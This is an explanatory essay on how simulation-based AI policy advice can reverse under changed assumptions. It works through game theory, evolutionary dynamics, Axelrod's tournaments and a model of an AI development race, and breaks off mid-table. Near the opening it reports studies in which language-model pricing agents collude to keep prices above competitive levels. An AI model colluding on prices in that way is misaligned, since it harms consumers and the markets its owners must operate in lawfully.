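# How fragile are simulation-based policy conclusions about populations of AI agents?

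## How a simulation becomes a policy recommendation

Simulation is one of the few ways to study an AI policy before it takes effect. A researcher sets up a population of simulated agents, lets them interact many times, and compares what happens with and without a rule such as a safety mandate or a limit on data sharing. The agents may be AI systems that set prices, companies racing to build AI, or language models (programs trained to produce text) that play the part of people.

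Policy advice based on simulations can conflict. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most differences between language-model pricing agents weaken collusion, in which agents jointly keep prices above the competitive level. They suggested policies that promote diverse algorithms. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion, and that some mixtures collude more than the corresponding single-model markets.

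This can happen even if neither study contains an error. A recommendation depends on a series of choices, most of which researchers make before the simulation runs, and changing an early one can reverse the recommendation.

### From agents to advice

The steps from simulation to policy recommendation are much the same whatever the subject. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) goes through all of them in a model of teams racing to be first to reach supremacy in some field of AI. The model is small enough to follow by hand.

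1. Choose the agents and their strategies. A strategy is a complete rule that says what an agent does in every situation it may meet, and the strategy set is the list of strategies that agents in the model may use. The agents in the race are development teams with three strategies: always follow safety precautions, never follow them, or begin safely and then do whatever the rival did in the round before.
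2. Assign payoffs, the numbers that stand for how well each agent does. The fastest team wins a large prize at the end of the race. Safe teams bear a cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe teams move faster and run the risk of a setback that wipes out their earnings.
3. Run the model, or solve it with mathematics where it is simple enough. Han and colleagues let the teams in a population of 100 copy one another's strategies, with a bias towards copying the successful.
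4. Pick the outcome that counts as the prediction. Theirs is the share of time that the population spends, over the very long run, with each strategy in charge.
5. Compare outcomes with and without a policy. They set the average payoff when every team is safe against the average when every team is unsafe, and checked which of these two states the copying leads to.
6. Recommend. Where copying in a short race leads to the worse state, they advise regulation. Elsewhere they warn against rules that would reverse what the teams do anyway.

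Plans for larger simulations have the same parts. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes a policy simulation laboratory for AI with agent populations, a market and legal environment, interventions that change costs or constraints, and outcome measures ranging from harm reduction to market concentration. The proposal has no separate heading for choosing which outcome counts as the prediction. This choice is easy to overlook because a finished run already looks like a prediction, even when a different starting point or a longer run would have given a different result.

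### Games, equilibria and regret

The middle steps use terms from game theory. A game consists of a set of agents, a set of strategies for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every profile. A profile is a choice of one strategy for every agent.

The race gives a convenient example once it has only two teams and two strategies. Let the prize be worth 10 per round of a race at normal speed, let unsafe teams be 1.5 times as fast, and let the risk of a setback be 0.6. Two safe teams share the prize and get 5 each. An unsafe team that meets a safe one wins in two-thirds of the time, which raises the prize to 15 per round, but it keeps its winnings with a probability of only 0.4, so it gets 6 on average and the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams split the 15 and face the same risk, which leaves 3 each. (Han and colleagues also count small earnings and costs in every round. In their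 short race these come to at most two percent of the prize, and the table omits them.)

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Unsafe** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the team that chooses the row. In both columns, that team's best response, the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against what the other team is doing, is to be unsafe.

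A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Regret measures how far a profile is from meeting that condition. In their survey, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define the regret of agent i at a profile s as

regretᵢ(s) = [ max over s′ᵢ ∈ Sᵢ of uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ] − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the agent's strategy set, uᵢ its payoff and s₋ᵢ the strategies of all the others. The regret of the profile as a whole is the largest regret of any agent in it. When both teams are safe, either could move from 5 to 6, so the regret is 1. When one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe team could move from 0 to 3, so the regret is 3. When both are unsafe, a switch would cost a team 3, the regret is zero, and the profile is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each team gets 3 there, although both would get 5 if both were safe.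 That gap is the whole case for regulation in this little model.

A claim of equilibrium depends heavily on which strategies the modeller includes in the set Sᵢ in the formula. Zero regret means that no strategy in that set would give a higher payoff, but a strategy the modeller left out still might.

### Populations that learn by copying

A Nash equilibrium is a static condition that doesn't specify how agents would reach it. Evolutionary dynamics adds a process in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population by imitation or reproduction. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, trace the idea to the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, who equated payoff with reproductive success in the 1970s. For companies or software, the natural interpretation is imitation, since agents can copy whoever is doing better without having to work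 out the best strategy themselves.

The standard version for a very large population is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ is what that strategy earns against the current mix, and π̄ is the average payoff. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In the race, let x be the share of safe teams. A safe team earns 5x on average and an unsafe one earns 6x + 3(1 − x), so the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 3). The last factor is negative for every x from 0 to 1, so the share of safe teams falls toward zero from any mixed starting point.

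Because xᵢ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Traulsen and Hauert call such dynamics non-innovative. A strategy that has gone extinct or was never present cannot appear later.

The replicator equation also has no room for chance, which matters when the population is a few dozen firms. In finite-population imitation, one agent at a time looks at another and copies it with the probability

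1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

where π is the agent's own payoff, π′ the other's, and β the intensity of selection. With β at zero the agent tosses a coin. With a very high β it copies whenever the other earns more. Han and colleagues use 0.1, at which a team copies a rival that earns 10 points more with a probability of 0.73, and still copies a rival that earns 10 points less with a probability of 0.27. Such mistakes eventually make the population uniform, and it would then stay as it is for ever. Mutation, the random adoption of a strategy regardless of its payoff, starts it moving again. If mutations are rare, each mutant either disappears or takes over before the next one arrives. A mutant with no advantage at all takes over a population of 100 with a probability of one in a hundred. The population moves from one uniform state to another, and the long-run share of time in each state is the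 prediction that Han and colleagues report.

The two processes can give different results from the same payoffs, so the choice between them partly determines the conclusion. If the risk of a setback in the race rises from 0.6 to 0.7, an unsafe team gets 4.5 against a safe rival and 2.25 against an unsafe one, and safety becomes the best response to safety. Under the replicator equation, the population ends up all safe if more than about 82 percent of teams start safe, and all unsafe otherwise. In a finite population of 100 with rare mutation, unsafe newcomers need about 18 teams before they earn more than the rest, while safe newcomers need more than 80. Unsafe takeovers are so much easier that the population spends nearly all its time unsafe. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert make the general point in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* that dynamics derived for infinite populations may change qualitatively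 in finite ones.

### Agent-based models and empirical games

Many policy questions involve too much detail to write out by hand in a table. An agent-based model handles this detail by simulating many agents that follow stated rules, and the researcher observes the overall outcome. The rules can be as intricate as the programmer likes, but the method does not check whether an agent would do better with a different rule. Wellman and colleagues call agent-based modelling on its own "in a sense too flexible", because a researcher can find rules that produce almost any outcome.

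An empirical game is a table of payoffs that a researcher estimates by running a simulator on combinations of chosen strategies and then analyses as a game. In one example, three bidders compete in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the next item would add to the value of the items already won. Because the bidders are symmetric, the 27 combinations of strategies reduce to ten distinct ones, and simulation fills in the payoffs. If all three offer 70 percent, each earns 22.0. A bidder who alone drops to 50 percent would earn 29.9, so the regret, the most a bidder could gain by switching alone, is 7.9. If all three offer 30 percent, each earns 51.5 and no bidder gains by switching alone. This is the only equilibrium in which every bidder sticks to a single strategy.

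The table doesn't show whether an offer of 20 percent would earn even more, because nobody simulated that offer. Researchers keep the list of strategies short and choose it by judgement, partly because longer lists require too much computation. Ten interchangeable agents with twenty strategies each would already have about twenty million distinct strategy profiles. An empirical game therefore constrains the behaviour in a simulation only with respect to the strategies that researchers included.

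### Three populations under one name

"Simulated AI agents" can refer to three populations, which need quite different evidence. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research programme that includes all three.

In some simulations, such as the two pricing studies, the agents are AI systems acting for themselves or for an owner. The simulated agent can then be the same software as the deployed one, so the main doubts are whether the simulated market is realistic and whether next year's software will behave the same way. Much simpler models put a few fixed-rule programs among people who adapt. The 2026 research programme cites work of this kind in which a small fraction of unconditionally cooperative programs is enough to stabilise cooperation. But it also cites work in which the advantage of such programs depends on the intensity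 of selection (β in the copying rule), a parameter few policymakers would think to ask about.

Other models, such as the race, represent the firms or states that develop AI. In the race, the agents are organisations, the strategies are a modeller's guess at what a board or ministry might decide, and AI appears only as a prize and a hazard. The relevant evidence for judging such a model is how companies and governments behave, and tests of AI systems add little.

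In the last kind of simulation, language models stand in for people, such as voters, households, patients or residents of a town about to flood. Any policy conclusion then depends on whether the models behave like the people they replace. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) states that its simulations do not establish that the agents behave like their real-world counterparts, and that what a result means depends on what the agents represent. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that even lifelike behaviour is not enough, and that simulations also need explicit, testable assumptions about who interacts with whom and who sees what.

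Researchers disagree about how far these simulations should inform policy. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study in emergency preparedness, found them useful under specific conditions. It notes that national security strategy and long-term climate adaptation, by contrast, often lack a stable baseline to check simulations against. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations should not inform consequential decisions unless the population being simulated takes part and somebody is accountable for the result. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) attributes part of the problem to users treating simulations as forecasts, when they would be more useful for exploration.

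The populations are easy to confuse because the same language model can set a shop's prices, play the head of an AI company in a simulated race, or play a customer. Even good evidence that it sets prices as a deployed product would doesn't show that it behaves like an executive or a customer.

### What makes a conclusion fragile

Every simulation gives different numbers under different assumptions, and that alone is no reason to distrust its advice. Advice depends on the policy ranking, the order in which a model places the policies compared. A conclusion is fragile when a change of assumption that the evidence allows reverses the policy ranking. A change that makes a policy's benefit larger or smaller, and leaves the order as it was, does not count. (In the title of Keppo and colleagues' study the word describes collusion that breaks up easily, which is a different matter.)

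The race shows the difference. Suppose a rule that costs nothing to enforce obliges every team to be safe, so that each gets 5. Without the rule, take the long-run state of the finite population with rare mutation as the prediction. Keep the speed of unsafe teams at 1.5 and vary only the risk of a setback:

| Risk of a setback | Population without the rule | Average payoff without the rule | Average payoff with the rule |
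|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unsafe | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | Unsafe | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | Unsafe | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | Safe | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The benefit of the rule falls from 2.0 at a risk of 0.6 to 0.5 at a risk of 0.4. The rule still ranks first, but the drop would matter to a ministry that had to pay for enforcement. At a risk of 0.2 the rule does harm, so the ranking reverses. At 0.9 the teams are safe without the rule, and any enforcement cost would put it second.

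Han and colleagues derive the exact boundaries for a short race. If s is the relative speed of unsafe teams, universal safety is better for the teams when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, and copying favours safety without a rule when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and a safety rule improves the outcome only between them. Econometricians call such limits breakdown points, which measure how far one can depart from the baseline assumptions before a conclusion no longer holds (Masten and Poirier, 2022). For an analyst who starts from a risk of 0.6, the advice to regulate no longer holds if the risk falls below 0.33 or rises above 0.78.

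Whether this makes the advice fragile depends on what the evidence allows, which is the other half of the definition. If accident records showed that the risk was between 0.5 and 0.7, the advice would not be fragile with respect to that assumption, although it might be with respect to others. No such records exist for a race to AI supremacy. Han and colleagues say they built a model because sufficient data are not yet available. An unconditional recommendation to regulate would therefore be fragile. Theirs is conditional on the risk and the speed, which makes it more defensible, but to apply it a policymaker would need two numbers that nobody has measured.

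More computing does not remove this kind of doubt. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) divides the uncertainty of a statistical estimate into uncertainty from sampling, which shrinks as data accumulate, and uncertainty from a wrong specification, which does not. In its example, a room full of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but beyond a certain point only a micrometer would give a more accurate figure. Extra simulation runs, like extra volunteers, make the estimates more precise, but only for the payoffs of strategies on the list. They give no information about the strategies missing from it.

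## What happens when a strategy is left out

Researchers have studied the effect of missing strategies most thoroughly in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two agents earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The two-team race in the previous section is a prisoner's dilemma in which acting safely corresponds to cooperating. Studies of the repeated game have included anywhere from two strategies to more than 30,000. Their results differ on whether cooperation lasts, even though the payoffs are often identical.

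### One game, three lists

Suppose two agents each score 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. After each round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Always Cooperate and Always Defect make the same move every round. Tit for Tat, like the third strategy in the race, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. The table gives the expected total score for an agent that uses the strategy in the row.

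| | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always Defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

A defector gets an average of 14 from Tit for Tat because it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are nine on average.

When the only strategies are Always Cooperate and Always Defect, cooperation dies out from any mixed start. This is because a defector earns 50 against a cooperator, where a cooperator would earn 30, and 10 against another defector, where a cooperator would earn 0.

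Now add Tit for Tat, and take a population that it shares with defectors alone. If x is the share of Tit for Tat, it earns more than Always Defect when

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x)

which simplifies to x > 1/17. Above about 6 percent, Tit for Tat spreads until everyone cooperates.

Always Cooperate is still on the list, and in a population of Tit for Tat it earns the same 30 as everyone else. Agents have no reason to copy it or avoid it, so its share drifts up and down by chance. When its share is y, a newly arrived defector earns 50y + 14(1 − y), which exceeds 30 once y passes 4/9. Until then every agent cooperates in every round, so someone who recorded only behaviour would get no warning.

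Under the replicator equation, the outcome depends on how far the population has drifted toward Always Cooperate when a few defectors arrive. If Always Cooperate holds between 4/9 and 8/9 of the population, the defectors multiply at its expense until Tit for Tat has gained enough ground to drive them out. This can take a while, and if Always Cooperate starts at 80 percent, defectors reach nearly 80 percent of the population before they decline. If Always Cooperate holds more than 8/9, too few agents retaliate and defection takes over permanently.

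Suppose a regulator could enforce cooperation at a cost of 5 per agent per match.

| Strategies on the list | Payoff without enforcement | Payoff with enforcement | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate, Always Defect | 10 | 25 | Enforce cooperation |
| Always Defect, Tit for Tat (above 1/17) | 30 | 25 | Make sure that a few agents reciprocate, then leave them alone |
| All three | 30, with a risk of collapse towards 10 | 25 | Watch how many agents would still retaliate, and keep enforcement in reserve |

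Enforcement drops from first place to second when Tit for Tat is added to the list of strategies, although no payoff has changed. A campaign for unconditional cooperation would be futile in the first model. It could do harm only with the full list, by replacing the agents that keep defectors out.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for Tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with the payoffs used above. In the first, 14 specialists submitted programs, Axelrod added one that moved at random, and every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants knew the first result. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy is nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving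 and clear, and he recommended this approach for real-world conflicts.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament. The eight highest-ranked programs were all nice, so they earned almost the same from one another. Their order depended largely on two lower-ranked programs, by Downing and by Graaskamp, which Axelrod himself called kingmakers. Each pairing was a separate match, so it is easy to drop a program from the published scores and rank the rest again:

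| Programs in the tournament | Winner and average points per match | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | Tit for Tat, 504.5 | 1st |
| Without Graaskamp's | Tideman and Chieruzzi's, 514.1 | 2nd, 497.9 |
| Without Downing's | Nydegger's, 509.3 | 2nd, 497.9 |
| Without both | Nydegger's, 515.2 | 8th, 490.3 |

Tit for Tat scored 597 points against each of the two kingmakers, Downing's and Graaskamp's programs, close to the 600 it would have scored with full cooperation. Nydegger's program scored 158 against Downing's, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's scored 310 against Graaskamp's. If either Downing or Graaskamp had declined the invitation to enter, Tit for Tat would have come second.

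The tournament's rules also affected the results. Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final, repeating this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit for Tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs by matches won instead of points, Tit for Tat came last, since it can never outscore the agent it is playing. This ranking is weaker evidence against Axelrod, because someone who wants agents to do well together has little reason to count victories. The other results support their conclusion that policy advice based on the tournaments needs qualification.

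The result of the second tournament holds up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the 63 original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the highest average score and came first in about 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, a more elaborate version of Tit for Tat that tries to break out of cycles of retaliation, won another 31 percent. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

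Knight and colleagues then added newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. With one newcomer, Tit for Tat stayed first in 177 of the 209 cases, or 85 percent. In the other 32, the newcomer didn't win but changed which of the original programs did, as the kingmakers had done in the first tournament. The 85 percent comes from scores averaged over many repetitions, which removes most of the luck behind the 63 percent, so the higher figure doesn't mean that newcomers helped Tit for Tat. It won in 72 percent of the cases with two newcomers, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

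Tit for Tat's resilience comes partly from the other programs in the tournament. Many entrants had written programs to resemble Tit for Tat or to work well with it, and the programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves. When Knight and colleagues made one move in a hundred go wrong at random, Tit for Tat lost its lead and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. They add that this test is not entirely fair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included errors. In an error-free tournament with a combined field of 272 strategies, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, again Borufsen's, came sixteenth.

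Larger studies confirm that the winner depends on which strategies enter. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) repeated a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, and Tit for Tat never won. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) ran 45,686 tournaments, each with a random selection of 3 to 195 strategies. The tournaments were of four types: matches of fixed length, matches with random errors, matches that could end after any round, and matches with both errors and random endings. Tit for Tat did best in matches of fixed length, where it typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking. Trained strategies led in that type, as might be expected, since their designers had trained them against strategies from the same library. None of the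 top 15 in that type reached the top 15 in any other.

Even that last finding depends on the range of error rates. Glynatsi and Knight let the rate take any value from 0 to 1, and above one half a program mostly does the opposite of what its author intended. The leaders in the tournaments with errors ranked highly because of those extreme cases. The published version of the study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), counted only error rates up to 0.1. The top 15 in the tournaments with errors changed completely, and several leaders from the error-free matches now did well there too. In both versions, no strategy does well everywhere. The published version also reports that winners tend to cooperate about as often as the field they are in, so good advice for one agent depends on what the others are.

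Axelrod also let the 63 programs evolve, with higher-scoring programs becoming more common. Tit for Tat ended up the most common, which persuaded many readers that evolution favours it. In a review of Axelrod's later book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore points out that Tit for Tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. With other starting shares, a different program usually came first. Bruce Linster later started instead with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can carry out. Grim, which cooperates until the other agent defects once and then defects forever, often took over more than half the population. This result contradicts Axelrod's advice to forgive, but not his advice to retaliate.

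### How much the agents can remember

Most researchers do not pick strategies one by one. They set a limit on memory and include everything that fits within it. This looks less arbitrary, but the limit still decides what is missing. In Kretz (2011), *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, every deterministic strategy within a given memory limit plays every other one and itself. Strategies with below-average scores then drop out, round after round, until the survivors all score the same. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and long matches, the winners are:

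| What a strategy can remember | Number of strategies | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent's last move | 8 | Always Defect |
| Its own and the other agent's last move | 32 | Tit for Tat and Grim |
| The other agent's last two moves | 128 | A strategy that opens with a defection and later cooperates only when the other agent has just switched from cooperation to defection |

An analyst would conclude either that cooperation is hopeless or that it is the natural outcome, depending on whether they stopped at the first row or the second. The result in the first row also depends on the payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator falls from 5 to 4, Tit for Tat wins. Kretz recommends checking any conclusion against other payoffs whenever the real situation does not determine them.

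Memory also matters when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both agents defect in it. Then nothing they do in the round before can affect the final one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If every strategy is available, the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. But an agent with too little memory to count the rounds cannot tell which is the last, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium. Binmore reports that Axelrod's evolutionary simulation inadvertently used matches of fixed length. Cooperation survived because none of the 63 programs exploited the ending.

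A longer list of strategies doesn't always hurt cooperation. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) also studies matches with a known last round, and adds strategies that respond in different ways to an unexpected move in the first round. When these are included, the population can cycle, with cooperators returning after a period of defection. So an analyst who knows only that strategies are missing can't tell whether to adjust the conclusion toward more cooperation or less.

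### The folk theorem

In repeated games, testing longer lists of strategies doesn't eventually lead to one right answer, and game theorists knew this decades before Axelrod's tournaments. Several of them independently proved the folk theorem in the 1950s, which covers repeated games where another round is likely enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, it implies that any average payoffs possible in the game can arise in some Nash equilibrium, as long as both agents get at least as much as they would from mutual defection.

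Under the payoffs above, suppose both agents cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, and each defects forever if the other departs from this timetable. An agent that keeps to the timetable earns 20.5 points on average. If it defects in the first round, it gets 5 points and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14. The same comparison applies in every later odd round. Departing in an even round means cooperating with a defector, which loses a point immediately. So the timetable is an equilibrium. Constant cooperation backed by the same threat is also an equilibrium, worth 30 points, and so is constant defection, worth 10. Other timetables give equilibria with payoffs between these two.

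A model that allows every strategy therefore gives no single prediction. When a model with a short list of strategies does give one, the choice of strategies largely determines which of these equilibria it predicts, often without the modeller intending it.

### Leaving an equilibrium in two steps

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, argue that none of these equilibria is durable when strategies are unrestricted and matches are long enough. The mechanism is the one that undermined Tit for Tat in the worked example. A neutral mutant, a new strategy that earns exactly as much as the established one, can become common by chance and then open the way for a strategy that could not have invaded on its own. They call this an indirect invasion, and they had earlier proved that a path of this kind leads out of every Nash equilibrium of the game.

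Defection is just as vulnerable. If everyone always defects, a new strategy that defects in the first round and then copies the other agent behaves exactly like the rest. It earns the same 10, so it can spread by chance. A second new strategy cooperates for two rounds before it starts copying. It earns only 8.1 against an unconditional defector, but it settles into cooperation with the first new strategy and earns 27. It does better than the unconditional defectors once the first new strategy makes up just over 10 percent of the population. This route out of defection does not exist on the three-strategy list.

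García and van Veelen tested whether such paths matter in practice by simulating populations of several hundred agents whose strategies could have any number of internal states. Mutations could add or remove a state, change the agent's action in a state, or change which state came next. The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. Using an algorithm that computes the best response to a given strategy, they found that the large populations spent almost all their time in Nash equilibria. At almost any moment, a check for regret against every possible strategy would therefore have found none, but it would not have revealed that the population would later leave the equilibrium.

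The argument proves that a way out exists but gives little indication of how long a population takes to find it. Axelrod's 1987 evolutionary runs covered 50 to 150 generations, while other runs that showed pronounced cycles lasted tens of thousands. A regulator who plans for a few years might reasonably care more about the equilibrium that comes first. Occasional mistakes also matter, because two strategies that behave identically in error-free play may respond differently to an error. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) allows for mistakes and examines which strategies can repel any invaders up to some minimum size. When matches are long and mistakes are rare, only strategies that return to full cooperation with their own copies can pass this test. This result gives a firmer forecast than the folk theorem, though the paper acknowledges that experiments have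 given little support to the strategy it proposes.

### Where new strategies come from

If new strategies can move a population out of every equilibrium, the share of time it spends cooperating depends on how often those strategies appear. García and van Veelen conclude that researchers should pay more attention to how agents explore new strategies than to which strategy "wins". They also doubt that populations of cleverer agents would be more stable, since their result covers every deterministic strategy, including ones too complicated for any computer to run.

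Most evolutionary models assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy on the list. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show how much this assumption can matter. With two strategies A and B and rare mutations, a population spends more time in A when

μ(B→A) × ρ(A) > μ(A→B) × ρ(B)

where μ(B→A) is the probability that a B mutates into an A, and ρ(A) is the probability that a single A then takes over a population of B. Unless selection is infinitely strong, some ratio of mutation rates will offset any disadvantage in payoffs.

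They then apply the idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They call the usual set of Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat biased, because two of the three strategies cooperate fully with their own kind. A population that changed strategies at random, with no selection, would therefore spend two-thirds of its time in cooperation. So they use all eight strategies that consist of a first move, a move to make if the other agent has just cooperated, and a move to make if it has just defected. Only the same two of these eight cooperate fully with their own kind.

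When any strategy can mutate into any other, Tit for Tat is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities. When a mutation can change only one instruction at a time, with the same list of strategies and the same payoffs, Always Defect overtakes Tit for Tat at a much lower intensity, and the population cooperates much less. The two strategies differ in two instructions, so a single mutation can no longer turn Always Defect into Tit for Tat. The one-instruction version is arguably more realistic for companies or software that adjust an existing rule instead of replacing it, but few models of such populations provide evidence on this.

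García and Traulsen also give an example about punishment, which is closer to regulation. Agents may contribute to a common project, free-ride on it, stay out, or contribute and also pay to fine free-riders. With these four strategies and uniform mutation, contributors who punish make up the population most of the time, which suggests that members can police themselves. Expanding the list to 24 strategies lets every type punish any other, so agents who stay out can fine those who contribute. At the reference intensity of selection, contributors who punish free-riders remain the most common type, but no strategy dominates, and agents who stay out and punish contributors are among the three most common types. The case for self-policing therefore depended partly on leaving out strategies that punish contributors.

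*Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) finds a similar dependence when strategies consist of probabilities instead of fixed instructions. Whether evolution ends in cooperation or defection depends on the mutation rate, the rate at which agents are replaced, and the length of their memory.

### When a short list is enough

Short lists of strategies have practical advantages. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) notes that exact results are hard to derive even for strategies that remember only one round, which is why many studies use a handful of representative ones. With three strategies, as above, a reader can check every step by hand and see which payoff drives the result, which nobody can do with 272.

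A short list of strategies is also right when the real agents use few rules. If most sellers in a market rely on two or three commercial pricing programs with fixed rules, those programs are the strategy set, and adding thousands of theoretical alternatives would obscure the forecast. The modeller then needs evidence about which rules are in use and how quickly new ones could appear. This evidence is much easier to get for software on sale than for the boards and ministries in a model of an AI race.

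Axelrod's second tournament is also somewhat reassuring. Knight and colleagues reproduced its main findings after 45 years, and most programs kept roughly their old rank. They also confirmed a less famous result, that a program's scores against just five of the 63 opponents predict its overall average. In the reproduction, those scores account for about 96 percent of the variation between programs. So a few well-chosen strategies can apparently stand in for a much larger field. But Axelrod identified the five from the full tournament's results, which a modeller who starts with a short list doesn't have. Automated searches for missing strategies, covered in a later section, are one way to get such results.

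## Models of AI races and AI regulation

Models of AI policy usually include only a few strategies, and the race between AI developers in the first section has three. Later studies, many by overlapping groups of researchers, have added a strategy to the race, placed the developers on a network, or added AI users, and each change altered at least part of the policy advice.

### The race and its payoffs

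In the race modeled by Han and colleagues, a team that always works safely needs W rounds to finish, and a team that never does needs W/s, where s is the relative speed of unsafe work. The prize is B, and teams that finish together share it. In every round the teams also divide a market benefit b, and a safe team pays a cost c. The probability of a setback is p for a team that is unsafe throughout, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe only some of the time. A regulator may also catch an unsafe team in any round, and the team then loses that round's market benefit.

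In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. The main example has a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round against a market benefit of 4. Without the small terms, the payoffs in units of B/W are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

These are the payoffs for Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Conditionally Safe starts safe and then copies its rival. Against an unsafe rival, it falls behind in the first round, never catches up and wins nothing. In a short race, it therefore earns exactly as much as Always Safe against every opponent.

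Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s, the first of the two thresholds in the opening section. The second threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), depends on the model's method for selecting between equilibria, the subject of the next section.

The first threshold depends on how payoffs are counted. The model averages them per round, and two unsafe teams collect the same prize as two safe ones in fewer rounds. Averaging makes sense if finishing early is valuable, for instance because the teams can start another race. If the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, the speed s drops out of the comparison, and safety is better for the two teams at any risk above zero. At a speed of 1.5 and a risk of 0.2, two safe teams get 0.5 each under either method, while two unsafe teams get 0.6 each with per-round averaging and 0.4 each if timing does not matter.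 A safety rule would therefore lower the unsafe teams' payoffs in the first case and raise them in the second.

### Three zones of advice

The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. At a speed of 1.5 they are:

| Zone | Risk of a setback | Better for the teams | What copying favours | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Do not enforce safety |
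| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Regulate unsafe work |
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | No regulation needed |

Han and colleagues add that encouraging risk-taking in the innovation zone, and safety in the compliance zone, could be useful while teams are still exploring and do not reliably copy the most successful teams.

The advice to promote risk-taking is stronger for long races, where the prize is so distant that the market benefit matters more. Under some conditions, copying in these races leads teams to develop safely although they would all earn more by being unsafe. The recommendation is to promote faster, unsafe development and to monitor less.

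Part of this advice depends on the Conditionally Safe strategy, which makes a large difference in long races but none in short ones. With a market benefit of 4, a safety cost of 1, a speed of 1.5 and no monitoring, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk. The teams therefore do better working unsafely when the risk is below 0.5. Under the published formulas, Always Safe has the advantage over Always Unsafe only when the risk is above 0.64, while Conditionally Safe has it when the risk is above 0.25.

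| Risk | Better for the teams | Advice without Conditionally Safe | Advice with Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
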